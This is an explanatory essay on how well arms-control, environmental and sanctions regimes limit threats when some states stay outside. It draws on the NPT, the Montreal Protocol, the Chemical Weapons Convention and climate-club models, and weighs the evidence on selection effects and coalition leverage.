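# How well control regimes suppress threats when some states stay outside

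## What is a non-universal control regime, and how can its success be judged?

A control regime is a set of rules, with some means of monitoring or enforcement, that restricts a dangerous technology, material or activity. The best known is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Five states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) count as nuclear powers under it. Every other party promises not to build or acquire nuclear weapons, and in return may develop civil nuclear energy under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Other regimes cover money or goods. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and lists countries that fall short. Countries that make sensitive equipment agree on what they will refuse to sell, and to whom. These regimes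 are non-universal because none has ever covered every state.

Political scientists use the word "regime" more loosely. Krasner (1982), in *Structural causes and regime consequences*, gave the standard definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which the expectations of states converge in some area. A regime can meet that definition even if nobody enforces it. Marc Levy, Oran Young and Michael Zürn, who surveyed the literature as it turned from how regimes form to what makes them "effective", call regimes social institutions that influence the behaviour of states. This definition assumes much of what a study of effectiveness has to find out, namely whether the rules influence anybody. The narrower sense, rules plus some means of monitoring or enforcement, is therefore the safer one to start from.

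The coalition is the group of states that accept the rules and are willing to penalize states that do not. A holdout is a state that never joined the regime, has left it, or belongs to it while breaking its central rule. The coalition has leverage over a holdout when it can make holding out worse for that state than complying. Leverage therefore depends on the holdout as well as the coalition, and the same threat to cut off trade may sway a car exporter but have little effect on a government that trades with almost no one.

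### Four kinds of holdout

India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT. All three are among the nine nuclear-armed states listed in News.at's *Nuklearwaffenbestände nehmen laut SIPRI-Bericht weltweit zu*, a summary of the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The coalition can refuse to supply a state that never signed, or offer it better terms for joining, but it cannot accuse that state of breaching the treaty by arming.

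Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 and is accused of cheating. According to Infobae's *El régimen de Irán acelera un proyecto en el Parlamento para abandonar* (2026), the IAEA's board had again referred Iran's file to the UN Security Council by September 2026. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had made no checks on the ground for more than six months and had lost track of Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is below but close to weapons grade. Iran denies cheating and insists that its programme is peaceful. It suspended cooperation with the agency after American and Israeli strikes on its nuclear sites. The case shows why suspected cheating can be hard to judge, since inspectors can no longer collect the evidence that would settle the matter.

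Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea, which withdrew in 2003, is the only state ever to have used the clause, according to *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* in the Russian magazine Профиль. Members of Iran's parliament have drafted a bill to withdraw, though the foreign ministry says that Tehran remains a party for now. The clause means that a state can lawfully acquire much nuclear knowledge as a member and then leave.

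Russia's case is different again, because the rules target another state, North Korea. In 2017 the Security Council, where Russia has a permanent seat and a veto, barred all UN members from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory and gave them until 2019 to send such workers home. The aim was to cut off money for North Korea's weapons programmes. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had monitored the sanctions for 15 years, and the panel disbanded the next month. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team as a substitute. Its report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) covers the workers.

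In an accompanying statement, which Tulsa Today printed as *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), the eleven governments estimated that 15,000 to 30,000 North Koreans were working in Russia at the end of 2025, some of them in drone factories, and accused Moscow of disguising them as students through a special visa scheme. China hosts more, an estimated 20,000 to 70,000. Worldwide, the labourers brought in an estimated $450 million to $800 million in 2025. These estimates come from interested governments, rely partly on their own intelligence, and have wide ranges that suggest considerable guesswork. The veto is a matter of public record. The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* describes a sanctions regime that Moscow "once helped enforce". A member that stops enforcing may harm a coalition more than a state that stayed out, because it offers the target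 a market and can also block the regime's own institutions from inside.

### Why partial coverage is worth studying

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to fear even one state staying outside a control regime. He uses the term "black ball" for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. None has been invented so far, but he lists biological weapons, swarms of killer drones and artificial intelligence among the possible sources. His hypothesis, which he does not claim to know is true, is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual, nothing reliably makes states cooperate where their vital interests are at stake,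 and human motives vary so widely that a few people would cause mass destruction at any cost to themselves. Bostrom argues that cities would not have lasted long if a nuclear bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. He thinks two remedies together would protect against most such inventions: surveillance close enough to intercept anybody who begins preparing an attack, and a global authority able to compel states. For a germ that could kill billions after a single malicious use, he writes that it would be unacceptable for "even a single state" to lack the necessary controls.

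Many people fear a world government as much as the threats it would be meant to suppress. Bostrom grants that it would be a single point of failure, since a pernicious ideology that captured it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. People would also have no other country to escape to. Responding to Bostrom before the argument appeared in a journal, the economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. A coalition of most states is a possible middle course. People could still leave it and rival governments could still do things differently, but for the same reason some states would stay outside its rules. Bostrom allows for partial measures, such as having a few closely monitored firms make synthetic DNA to order instead of selling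 the machines to anyone, but cautions that their protection covers only some scenarios and may not last. How much they protect is partly an empirical question, and older regimes provide evidence on it.

### Spread, delay and worst case

People who disagree about whether a regime "works" are often measuring different things. Three yardsticks keep them apart.

Spread is the number of states that try to get what the regime forbids. By this measure the nuclear record looks good. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, a profile of the political scientist from about 2014, nearly a dozen countries started bomb programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since. The count includes states that started a programme and later gave it up.

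Delay is the time and cost that the regime adds for those who try anyway. Secrecy may add only a year or two. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima with the help of spies in the American project, and Bostrom, relying on the historian David Holloway, writes that without them it would have succeeded within another year or two. Delay has value only if, in the meantime, someone develops a defence, a hostile government falls, or the parties strike a deal.

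The worst case is what the most capable holdout can still do. SIPRI estimates reported in The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* put North Korea's arsenal at about 60 warheads in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier, with enough fissile material for at least 30 more. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons to other states would not make those warheads less destructive.

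An invented case shows how much measures of a regime's success can disagree. Suppose that without a regime ten states would try to build a certain weapon, and each would need five years. With the regime only two try, and each needs fifteen years. One gives up and the other succeeds. The regime has cut the number of attempts by four fifths and made each take ten years longer, which most diplomats would call a triumph. If the weapon is a nuclear bomb, they may be right. The successful state can destroy cities, but its neighbours can threaten to retaliate, as nuclear powers have done to each other for decades. If the weapon is a contagious pathogen whose single release could kill billions, the regime has failed despite the same reduction and delay, because one holdout is enough to cause the catastrophe. Cutting the holdouts from ten to one then removes far less than nine tenths of the danger.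 The worst case depends mostly on the weapon, so judging a regime by its leaks requires knowing how much harm a leak could do.

### The world without the regime

All three yardsticks need a comparison that nobody can observe, namely what the same states would have done had the regime not existed. This is the counterfactual. The obvious substitute is to compare members with outsiders, and the substitute misleads whenever the two groups differed to begin with. That distortion is the selection effect. It can be written as a small sum:

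observed gap = effect of the regime on its members + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose 5% of a treaty's members try to build a weapon and 40% of outsiders do, a gap of 35 percentage points. If 15% of the members would have tried without the treaty, the treaty accounts for 10 of those points. The other 25 exist because the states that signed already had little interest in the weapon.

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), the political scientist Jana von Stein studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, whose signatories promise to let residents obtain foreign currency for ordinary payments abroad. In data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted these payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (about 26%), and non-signatories did so in 1,326 of 1,746 (about 76%). The political scientist Beth Simmons had earlier adjusted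 for measurable differences between countries and still found signatories up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions. But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before signature. The IMF had been urging countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. When von Stein also accounted for unmeasured differences, such as how much a government values sound policy, signing itself seemed to do little to constrain governments.

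*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* drew a reply in the same year. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that selection is a problem but disputes the result, arguing that von Stein's estimator rests on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors vary, and that a treaty can both screen its entrants and constrain them. The second point is sound, because evidence that members behaved better before joining does not prove that membership had no effect. The IMF case also does not carry over directly to weapons, because the Fund neither rewards countries for signing nor punishes them for refusing, whereas the regimes discussed here depend on rewards and punishments. The case does show that a 50-point gap between members and outsiders can shrink a great deal on closer analysis.

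With sanctions, the bias usually runs the other way and hides success. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a government that would rather give in than suffer sanctions has good reason to do so when threatened. Most successes should therefore come from threats that are never carried out, and a list of imposed sanctions will consist largely of cases where the government was least likely to yield.

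Counting only the states that a regime sanctions can understate its success. Suppose ten states each want a certain weapon, and a coalition threatens to cut off trade with any state that starts a programme. Seven of them value the trade more than the weapon and never begin, so the threat prevents seven programmes. The other three trade little, or want the weapon above everything, and they complete their programmes despite sanctions. A historian who studies only sanctions episodes will find three failures and might conclude that sanctions do not work.

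It would be just as wrong to credit the coalition with every state that stayed quiet. Perhaps the seven never wanted the weapon in the first place. The visible record would be identical:

| | The threat worked | The threat made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| States that would have started without a threat | 10 | 3 |
| States that started despite the threat | 3 | 3 |
| States under sanctions | 3 | 3 |
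| Programmes that the sanctions ended | 0 | 0 |
| Programmes that the threat prevented | 7 | 0 |

To tell the two worlds apart, a researcher has to look at the seven states where nothing happened. Useful evidence would include archival records of leaders weighing a programme against the loss of trade, or a drop in new programmes after the threat became believable. Miller (2014) makes a case of this kind for nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*.

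The example also explains why a coalition might go on punishing states that will not yield. If it stopped, the seven would notice. It is less certain that real governments calculate this way. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, report that sanctions often succeed at the threat stage, while imposed ones work in only about 30% of cases, which is the pattern that selection would produce. They then tested the usual explanation, in which each side bargains with an eye on the other's costs and stakes. It predicts that threats succeed more often when sanctions would cost the sender little and when the sender cares more about the issue. They found no support for these or the other predictions they tested, and concluded that the two sides seem to pay very little attention to each other. They suspect that the explanation lies in how officials enforce the law and how the economy adjusts.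 So there is evidence for the pattern in the ten-state example, but the reasoning it attributes to leaders remains an assumption.

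## Where does a coalition's leverage over outsiders come from?

The ten states in the earlier example had only their trade to lose, but a real coalition can put pressure on an outsider in other ways. In practice, it matters a good deal whether a method works automatically or needs a new decision each time.

Denial is the simplest source of leverage. The coalition refuses to supply an input that the forbidden activity needs, such as centrifuge parts or the precursor of a nerve agent. Even if a government still wants the weapon, denial makes it more expensive and slower to get. This works until the target finds another seller or learns to make the input itself.

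A coalition can offer trade, technology or finance only to states that accept its rules, which is called conditional access. The NPT, for example, promises civil nuclear energy under inspection. The same rule applies to every outsider, so no government has to single out a particular state to enforce it. A coalition can also offer side payments, which are money or help that a state receives for joining. A security guarantee, which is a promise to defend a state, can remove its reason for wanting the weapon. Both work only as far as the recipient believes they will be honored. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain signed in 1994, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

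Sanctions respond to something a state has done, so someone has to decide to impose them, and in the Security Council one permanent member can veto them. Secondary sanctions extend the penalty to third parties that deal with the target. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, many of the penalties it reimposed fell on foreign firms, some with no presence in the United States. A European bank that handled Iranian payments risked losing access to the much larger American market. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) begins from this case, in which one country coerced firms around the world over its allies' protests.

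### Seeing across a network and cutting a target off

Farrell and Newman trace a coalition's leverage over outsiders to the shape of the networks that carry money and information. In many of these networks, most traffic passes through a few hubs. A bank that wants to send payments abroad joins the system other banks already use, which makes that system more useful to the next bank, and eventually no bank can practically leave on its own. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result, weaponized interdependence, as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in such a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

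Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973 to replace the telex, and partly to avoid depending on a rival system owned by a New York bank. They did not design it as an instrument of foreign policy. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

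A government with authority over a network's hub can watch what crosses it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. FATF asked SWIFT for access to its records in 1992, and SWIFT refused, saying it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a duplicate of its records in Virginia. The Treasury then used the data, secretly at first, to trace terrorist financing.

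The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others access to a hub. In 2010 some 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions relied on SWIFT. In January 2012 an American pressure group accused the cooperative of helping Iran to finance a nuclear weapons programme. In February a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself, and in March the European Union prohibited it from serving the listed banks. SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, later said that the 2015 nuclear deal would depend on the lifting of sanctions, and the removal of the SWIFT measures became a key part of it. This is good evidence that the measures hurt, but it does not show how much they contributed on their own, because Europe also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012.

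A government with a hub on its territory gains leverage over outsiders only if its laws let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. The European Union had SWIFT's headquarters but no counterpart to the US Treasury's sanctions office, and Farrell and Newman doubt that it would have acted without American pressure. The United States collected enormous amounts of information from internet companies on its soil but seldom tried to cut anyone off, because it lacked the legal tools and thought that an open internet served its interests. Farrell and Newman also suggest that Washington might have struggled to get SWIFT to act against united European opposition. In 2018, however, SWIFT again disconnected Iranian banks under the threat of American sanctions while the European Union objected, which counts somewhat against that suggestion.

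The theory does not apply to every kind of trade. Oil has many sellers and no single hub, so it offers no comparable point of control. Anyone watching a hub also learns little about a state that trades and banks very little with the rest of the world.

### When does joining pay?

These sources of leverage fit into a single condition. A state complies when

*A + B + pS > V*

Here *A* is the access the state would lose by staying outside, *B* is the benefits of joining, including side payments and guarantees, *S* is the loss the sanction would cause the state, *p* is the probability that the coalition imposes it, and *V* is the net value of staying out before counting any of these. Denial lowers *V* by making the forbidden activity slower and more expensive.

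Suppose a government values staying out at 9 billion dollars a year. If it stays out, it loses access worth 4 billion, and if it joins, it gains benefits worth 1 billion. The coalition threatens a sanction that would cost 8 billion, but the government puts the chance of it at one in four, so the threat counts for only 2 billion. The incentives to join total 7 billion, so the state stays out. If it thought the sanction three times as likely, they would total 11 billion and it would join, even though the penalty was no harsher. A side payment of 3 billion would also be enough, as would a denial policy that reduced the value of the project from 9 billion to 6 billion. These measures would do little to sway a state that trades with almost nobody and believes its survival depends on the weapon, because the access it would lose (*A*) is worth close to zero and the value it places on staying out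 (*V*) is enormous.

So far *A*, the access that an outsider loses, has been a fixed number, but it depends on how many states are inside. The economist Scott Barrett has built much of his work on treaties around this point. Suppose there are 100 similar states, and trade with each of the others is worth 0.1 to a state. If *B* stays at 1, *pS* at 2 and *V* at 9, a state joins only if *A* exceeds 6. An outsider loses 4 and stays out when there are 40 members, but it loses 6.1 and joins when there are 61, which increases the loss for the remaining outsiders. Membership therefore tends towards either nearly all states or hardly any, and the number of members at which the direction changes is the tipping point.

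A trade ban costs the members something as well, because a state that joins must give up its trade with those still outside. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out the payoffs that Barrett used in 2016 for a treaty on pollution. Let *N* be the number of countries, *z* the number of other members, *Y* the amount that each member cuts (at a cost of 1 per unit), *b* the benefit to each country from every unit cut anywhere, and *g* the value of trade with one other country. Then:

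- payoff from joining = *bY(z + 1) − g(N − z − 1)*
- payoff from staying out = *bYz + Y − gz*

Subtracting the second from the first shows that a country gains by joining when *g(2z + 1 − N) > Y(1 − b)*. The right-hand side is what a country saves by letting others do the work. If that saving is 6, as in the example above, and *g* is 0.1 and *N* is 100, the tipping point rises from 61 members to 80. Early members of a trade ban lose the most, since most of the world is still outside, and a coalition that starts too small may never reach the size at which the ban begins to benefit it.

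### The Montreal Protocol

The strongest case for this kind of leverage is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which is not an arms control treaty. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone layer and which companies once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. Its drafters seem to have foreseen the problem of starting with few members. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of these chemicals had ratified it.

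Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties. UNEP's *Article 4* gives the original wording, which required each party to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, developing-country members could no longer export the substances to non-parties. The parties also had to list products containing the substances and then stop importing those products from non-parties. Article 3, printed in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), discouraged exports by richer members less directly. It defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. Each ton that a member sold to a non-party therefore used up part of its own shrinking allowance.

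The parties extended the import ban to each new group of chemicals they brought under control, as UNEP's page with the amended text shows. In an official message from about 1992, the Global Atmosphere Division warned that any state that failed to ratify the London Amendment, or to submit its data, would count as a non-party for the newer chemicals. It also offered an exemption to outsiders that could show they fully complied with the controls. A government with a constitutional or political objection to signing could therefore still avoid the penalty by complying.

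Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. By 2009, 196 governments had ratified it, practically every state in the world. The ozone hole over Antarctica is slowly closing. According to the *Montreal Protocol* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of Wikipedia's, the ozone layer is projected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

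Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, drawing on Barrett, credits the trade ban with drawing countries in. As more joined, the market open to non-signatories shrank, until a tipping point all but forced the rest to follow. This fits the arithmetic above and the fact that members hardly ever had to use the ban. But that record does not prove that the threat worked, any more than the record of the seven quiet states did in the earlier example. China and India, the two largest developing countries, are more informative. Both were outside when the trade rules came into force. In June 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs, with a three-year budget of 160 million dollars that would rise to 240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The ban presumably helped, because it threatened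 their hopes of exporting refrigerators, but both waited until the fund was agreed before joining.

Another explanation is that *V* was small. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, announced in 1988 that it would stop, and it had substitutes to sell. Once the big producers could make a replacement, a ban on the old product did them little harm and might even help them by driving older competitors out of the market. American regulators had estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States on balance even if no other country followed, because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. In those conditions, a modest penalty could persuade almost every country to join. The same penalty probably would not have worked if refrigeration had become much more expensive, and it is even less likely to work on a government that believes the forbidden thing guarantees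 its survival and has no ready substitute for it.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and it also limits trade with outsiders. Its strictest limits cover Schedule 1, a list of chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have few or no peaceful uses. A party may transfer these only to another party, according to a WTO guide to export rules. Members have also stopped trading Schedule 2 chemicals with outsiders, though these have some commercial uses. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Prohibition on exports and imports of Schedule 2 chemicals* forbids buying them from or selling them to any state outside the convention, with some exceptions.

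Membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention looks almost as complete as that of the Montreal Protocol. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) reproduces a 2024 paper by the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which lists 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified, and North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan have done neither. The convention's limits on trade with non-members have been in place for more than two decades and have not persuaded Israel, Egypt or North Korea to join. Egypt has long linked its refusal to Israel's position outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and a shortage of Schedule 2 solvents has little bearing on that dispute.

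This case differs from Montreal mostly in *A*. CFCs were in goods that every household wanted, so exclusion threatened whole industries. Schedule 1 chemicals, by definition, have next to no legitimate market, so a country gives up almost nothing by losing access to them. The rules seem to have had some effect where the trade did matter. In 1997 the American chemical industry pressed the Senate to ratify the convention, arguing partly that it would otherwise lose export sales it estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. For most other members, *V* was probably low from the start, as few armies now see much use in nerve gas.

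OPCW's archived list *Non-Member States* (2013) still included Angola, Myanmar and Syria in October 2013, all of which have since joined. Syria joined that month, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and with Russia pressing it to accept a deal. It kept using chemical weapons as a member, according to OPCW investigators. In terms of the joining condition, a very large *S* with a suddenly credible *p* got Syria to sign and led to the removal of its declared stockpile, but did not produce lasting compliance.

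Membership is also a poor guide to enforcement at home. According to OPCW (2025), 192 parties (99%) had designated a national authority to carry out the convention, but only 142 (74%) had a full legal basis for the regulations it calls for. Members without adequate customs law cannot fully enforce a ban on trade with outsiders.

### Climate clubs

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, but warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do this may lack credibility and legitimacy. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, examines how strong they would have to be. He starts from the fact that a country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit. In a simple version of his model, ten equal countries acting separately would each price carbon at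 a tenth of the efficient level. With the actual distribution of national incomes, the average price is about 12% of the efficient level. Voluntary coalitions hardly improve on this. As more countries join, the agreed price rises further above what each would choose alone, which increases the temptation to leave, so stable groups of identical countries have only two or three members.

His remedy is a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members, whatever its carbon content. He tested it in a model of 15 regions, with four carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and eleven tariff rates from zero to 10%. For each of the 44 combinations a search procedure looked for a set of members that no group of countries would want to change, whether by joining or by leaving. His worked example has the United States deciding whether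 to join the other high-income countries at a price of $25 a ton (billions of 2011 dollars a year):

| | US inside | US outside | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff on outsiders | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff on outsiders | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Staying outside under the tariff costs the United States $15.6 billion in trade, more than the $8.2 billion it saves by not joining. The larger part of the difference between joining and staying out, $36.7 billion, comes from the tariffs the United States would collect as a member from countries still outside. That part would disappear if everyone joined, and it depends on Nordhaus's stated assumption that outsiders do not retaliate.

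In the simulations, no region joined without a tariff. At a target carbon price of $12.50 or $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3% brought in every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to achieve more than nine tenths of the possible gains, and at $100 even a 10% tariff did not bring full participation. Nordhaus's explanation closely fits the joining condition, because the cost of complying climbs steeply with the carbon price while the cost of the tariff stays the same, so *V* comes to exceed *A*. At intermediate tariff rates, the $100 target even produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because so many countries preferred to pay the penalty. When he started the model from the Kyoto Protocol's original members, with no penalties, the coalition fell apart in every run.

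Nordhaus deliberately leaves out side payments. If three countries share a surplus of 300 equally and a majority can decide, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any division can be overturned by another such bargain. The Montreal fund was less vulnerable to this problem because the parties paid the costs of a phase-out and did not bargain over a common surplus.

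Two features of the climate club do not carry over to weapons. First, a small tariff can profit the country that levies it, whereas a government that refuses to sell machine tools or closes its banks to a target loses business. Members of a weapons regime therefore have a constant temptation to cheat that the club's members lack. Second, climate damage depends on total emissions, so a club can succeed without every region. With a $50 carbon price and a 6% tariff, Nordhaus's club still gained $228 billion a year when two regions stayed out. Two holdouts with a contagious pathogen could do severe harm even if every other state complied.

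Later work has lowered expectations even for climate agreements. Iverson (2024) models an agreement with a second tier of countries that must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. The stable first tier consists of only the United States and the European Union. Total abatement is four and a half times what countries would undertake separately, which is a third of the efficient amount.

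### How leverage wears out

Each use of a chokepoint gives other states a reason to build a way round it. Farrell and Newman expected targets to respond by isolating themselves, reshaping networks, or turning the network against its owner. After Western governments talked of cutting Russia off from SWIFT in 2014, Vladimir Putin said that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Russia's central bank built its own messaging system. China opened a system for cross-border payments in yuan in 2015, and after Washington briefly cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Beijing pushed harder to make its own chips.

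Alternatives to the American financial system and SWIFT have grown more slowly than speeches suggested. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company, INSTEX, to let European firms trade with Iran without touching the American financial system. It completed a single transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. Few European firms were willing to risk their American business for the Iranian market, a choice that secondary sanctions had already forced on them. Russia's messaging system helped its banks keep communicating with one another after the European Union removed several of them from SWIFT in 2022, but it has not replaced SWIFT abroad. Many banks in China's payment system still use SWIFT to send their instructions. Farrell and Newman, following Drezner, thought the real danger to American leverage was that allies would defect, because allies have the money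 and the hubs to build a rival network, as France, Germany and Britain tried and failed to do with INSTEX.

Counter-leverage has worked faster. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines about nine tenths of them. These metals are used to make strong magnets for electric motors, missiles and hard drives. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of the metals and the magnets made from them. Within weeks carmakers in several countries had to halt some production lines. In October China announced much wider rules, which would have covered goods made abroad with even tiny amounts of Chinese material, a technique the United States had pioneered in its own export controls. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, both countries suspended rules for a year. China suspended its October rules,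 and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies. In January 2026 China barred exports of dual-use goods to military users in Japan and warned firms in third countries not to pass such goods on, which is close to a secondary sanction.

This kind of retaliation affects *p* in the joining condition. The coalition can still impose the same sanction, but doing so now harms its own members more, and the target knows that. The October 2025 bargain is direct evidence, since Washington gave up an export control, at least temporarily, to keep magnets coming. Counter-leverage also weakens with use. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed a minimum price for its output. But mines and refineries take years to build, and until they are running China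 can repeat the threat.

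## Has the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons?

Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol risked losing access to a market that almost every country wanted. The penalty for staying out of the NPT is weaker. The treaty's main reward is help with civil nuclear technology, and in 2020 only 30 countries ran nuclear power stations. A government with no plans for a reactor gains little materially from joining, and one that badly wants the bomb may be willing to forgo that help. Yet almost every country has joined, and far fewer have built nuclear weapons than governments feared in the 1960s. Researchers still disagree about how much of that restraint the treaty caused.

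### What members promise and what inspectors check

The treaty recognises only five nuclear powers, the states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Article I forbids those five to hand over weapons or help others build them. To make up for this inequality, the treaty promises access to civil nuclear energy, and Article VI obliges all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

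Article III requires every non-nuclear member to accept safeguards from the IAEA. The government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with the operators' records, take samples, and install seals and cameras so that nobody can move material unnoticed between visits. They aim to notice in time if a state removes a "significant quantity", which for weapons-grade uranium means 25 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb.

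Inspectors who check only declared material will not find an undeclared plant. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how Iraq exploited this weakness while a member of the treaty. In 1991, after the Gulf War, Iraq was found to have a covert programme with a bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Arms control experts later concluded that it might have been less than a year from its first test. The IAEA's board then reaffirmed that inspectors must check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, and 133 countries had concluded one by the time of the essay. Inspectors still largely missed a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 in Syria, which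 had no such protocol in force.

Article X creates a different problem by letting states leave the treaty. A departing state must give its reasons to the other parties and the Security Council, but the treaty gives nobody the power to reject them. The standard safeguards agreement ends when the state leaves. A state can therefore build an enrichment plant under inspection, leave, and then use the plant to make bomb material, unless other governments stop it.

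### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The treaty has 191 parties, according to NTI, an American nuclear security foundation. That count includes North Korea, because the parties have never settled whether it left lawfully.

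The gap between forecast and outcome is, by itself, weak evidence of the treaty's effect. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and a warning meant to win support for a policy is a poor guide to what would have happened without it. He was also thinking mostly of which countries would be able to build a bomb. Dozens could do so today, according to CSIS, and most have never tried. The timing also makes it harder to credit the treaty, because the burst of new programmes between 1960 and 1980 continued through its first decade, and some of the governments responsible, such as South Korea's and Libya's, had already signed it.

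A better argument for the treaty is which countries have nuclear weapons. Of the four that have joined the original five nuclear powers, three never signed the treaty and the other, North Korea, left three years before its first test in 2006. CSIS argues that no state has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections, though American intelligence agencies suspected in the 1990s that North Korea, then still a member, had separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs. More important, sceptics can explain the same record by saying that states that wanted the bomb stayed out of the treaty or left it. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty and joined in 1991, only after dismantling them. Similarly, most of the countries in von Stein's study of the IMF had lifted their currency restrictions before they promised to.

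### Comparing members with similar outsiders

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this selection effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), using data on countries from 1970 to 2000. They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate its general willingness to make commitments, and from that its likelihood of ratifying the NPT. They then compared a member in a given year with a similar non-member that had about the same estimated likelihood of joining.

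A hypothetical example shows what the matching does. Suppose 100 countries sign treaties readily and another 100 do so reluctantly. Ninety of the willing countries join the NPT, but only 40 of the reluctant ones do. The treaty has no effect, and 2% of willing countries and 10% of reluctant ones pursue a bomb whether or not they are members. About 4.5% of members will then pursue one, against 8.9% of outsiders, because most outsiders are reluctant countries. The gap disappears when a researcher compares willing members with willing outsiders and reluctant members with reluctant outsiders.

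In the real data, a large gap between members and non-members remained after matching. A companion essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, estimated the chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, about a sixth as high. Such estimates depend on what the model assumes about a country's other characteristics, so the ratio is more informative than either percentage. Members were also less likely to succeed in acquiring a weapon. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that an unmeasured influence would have to be quite large to reverse their result.

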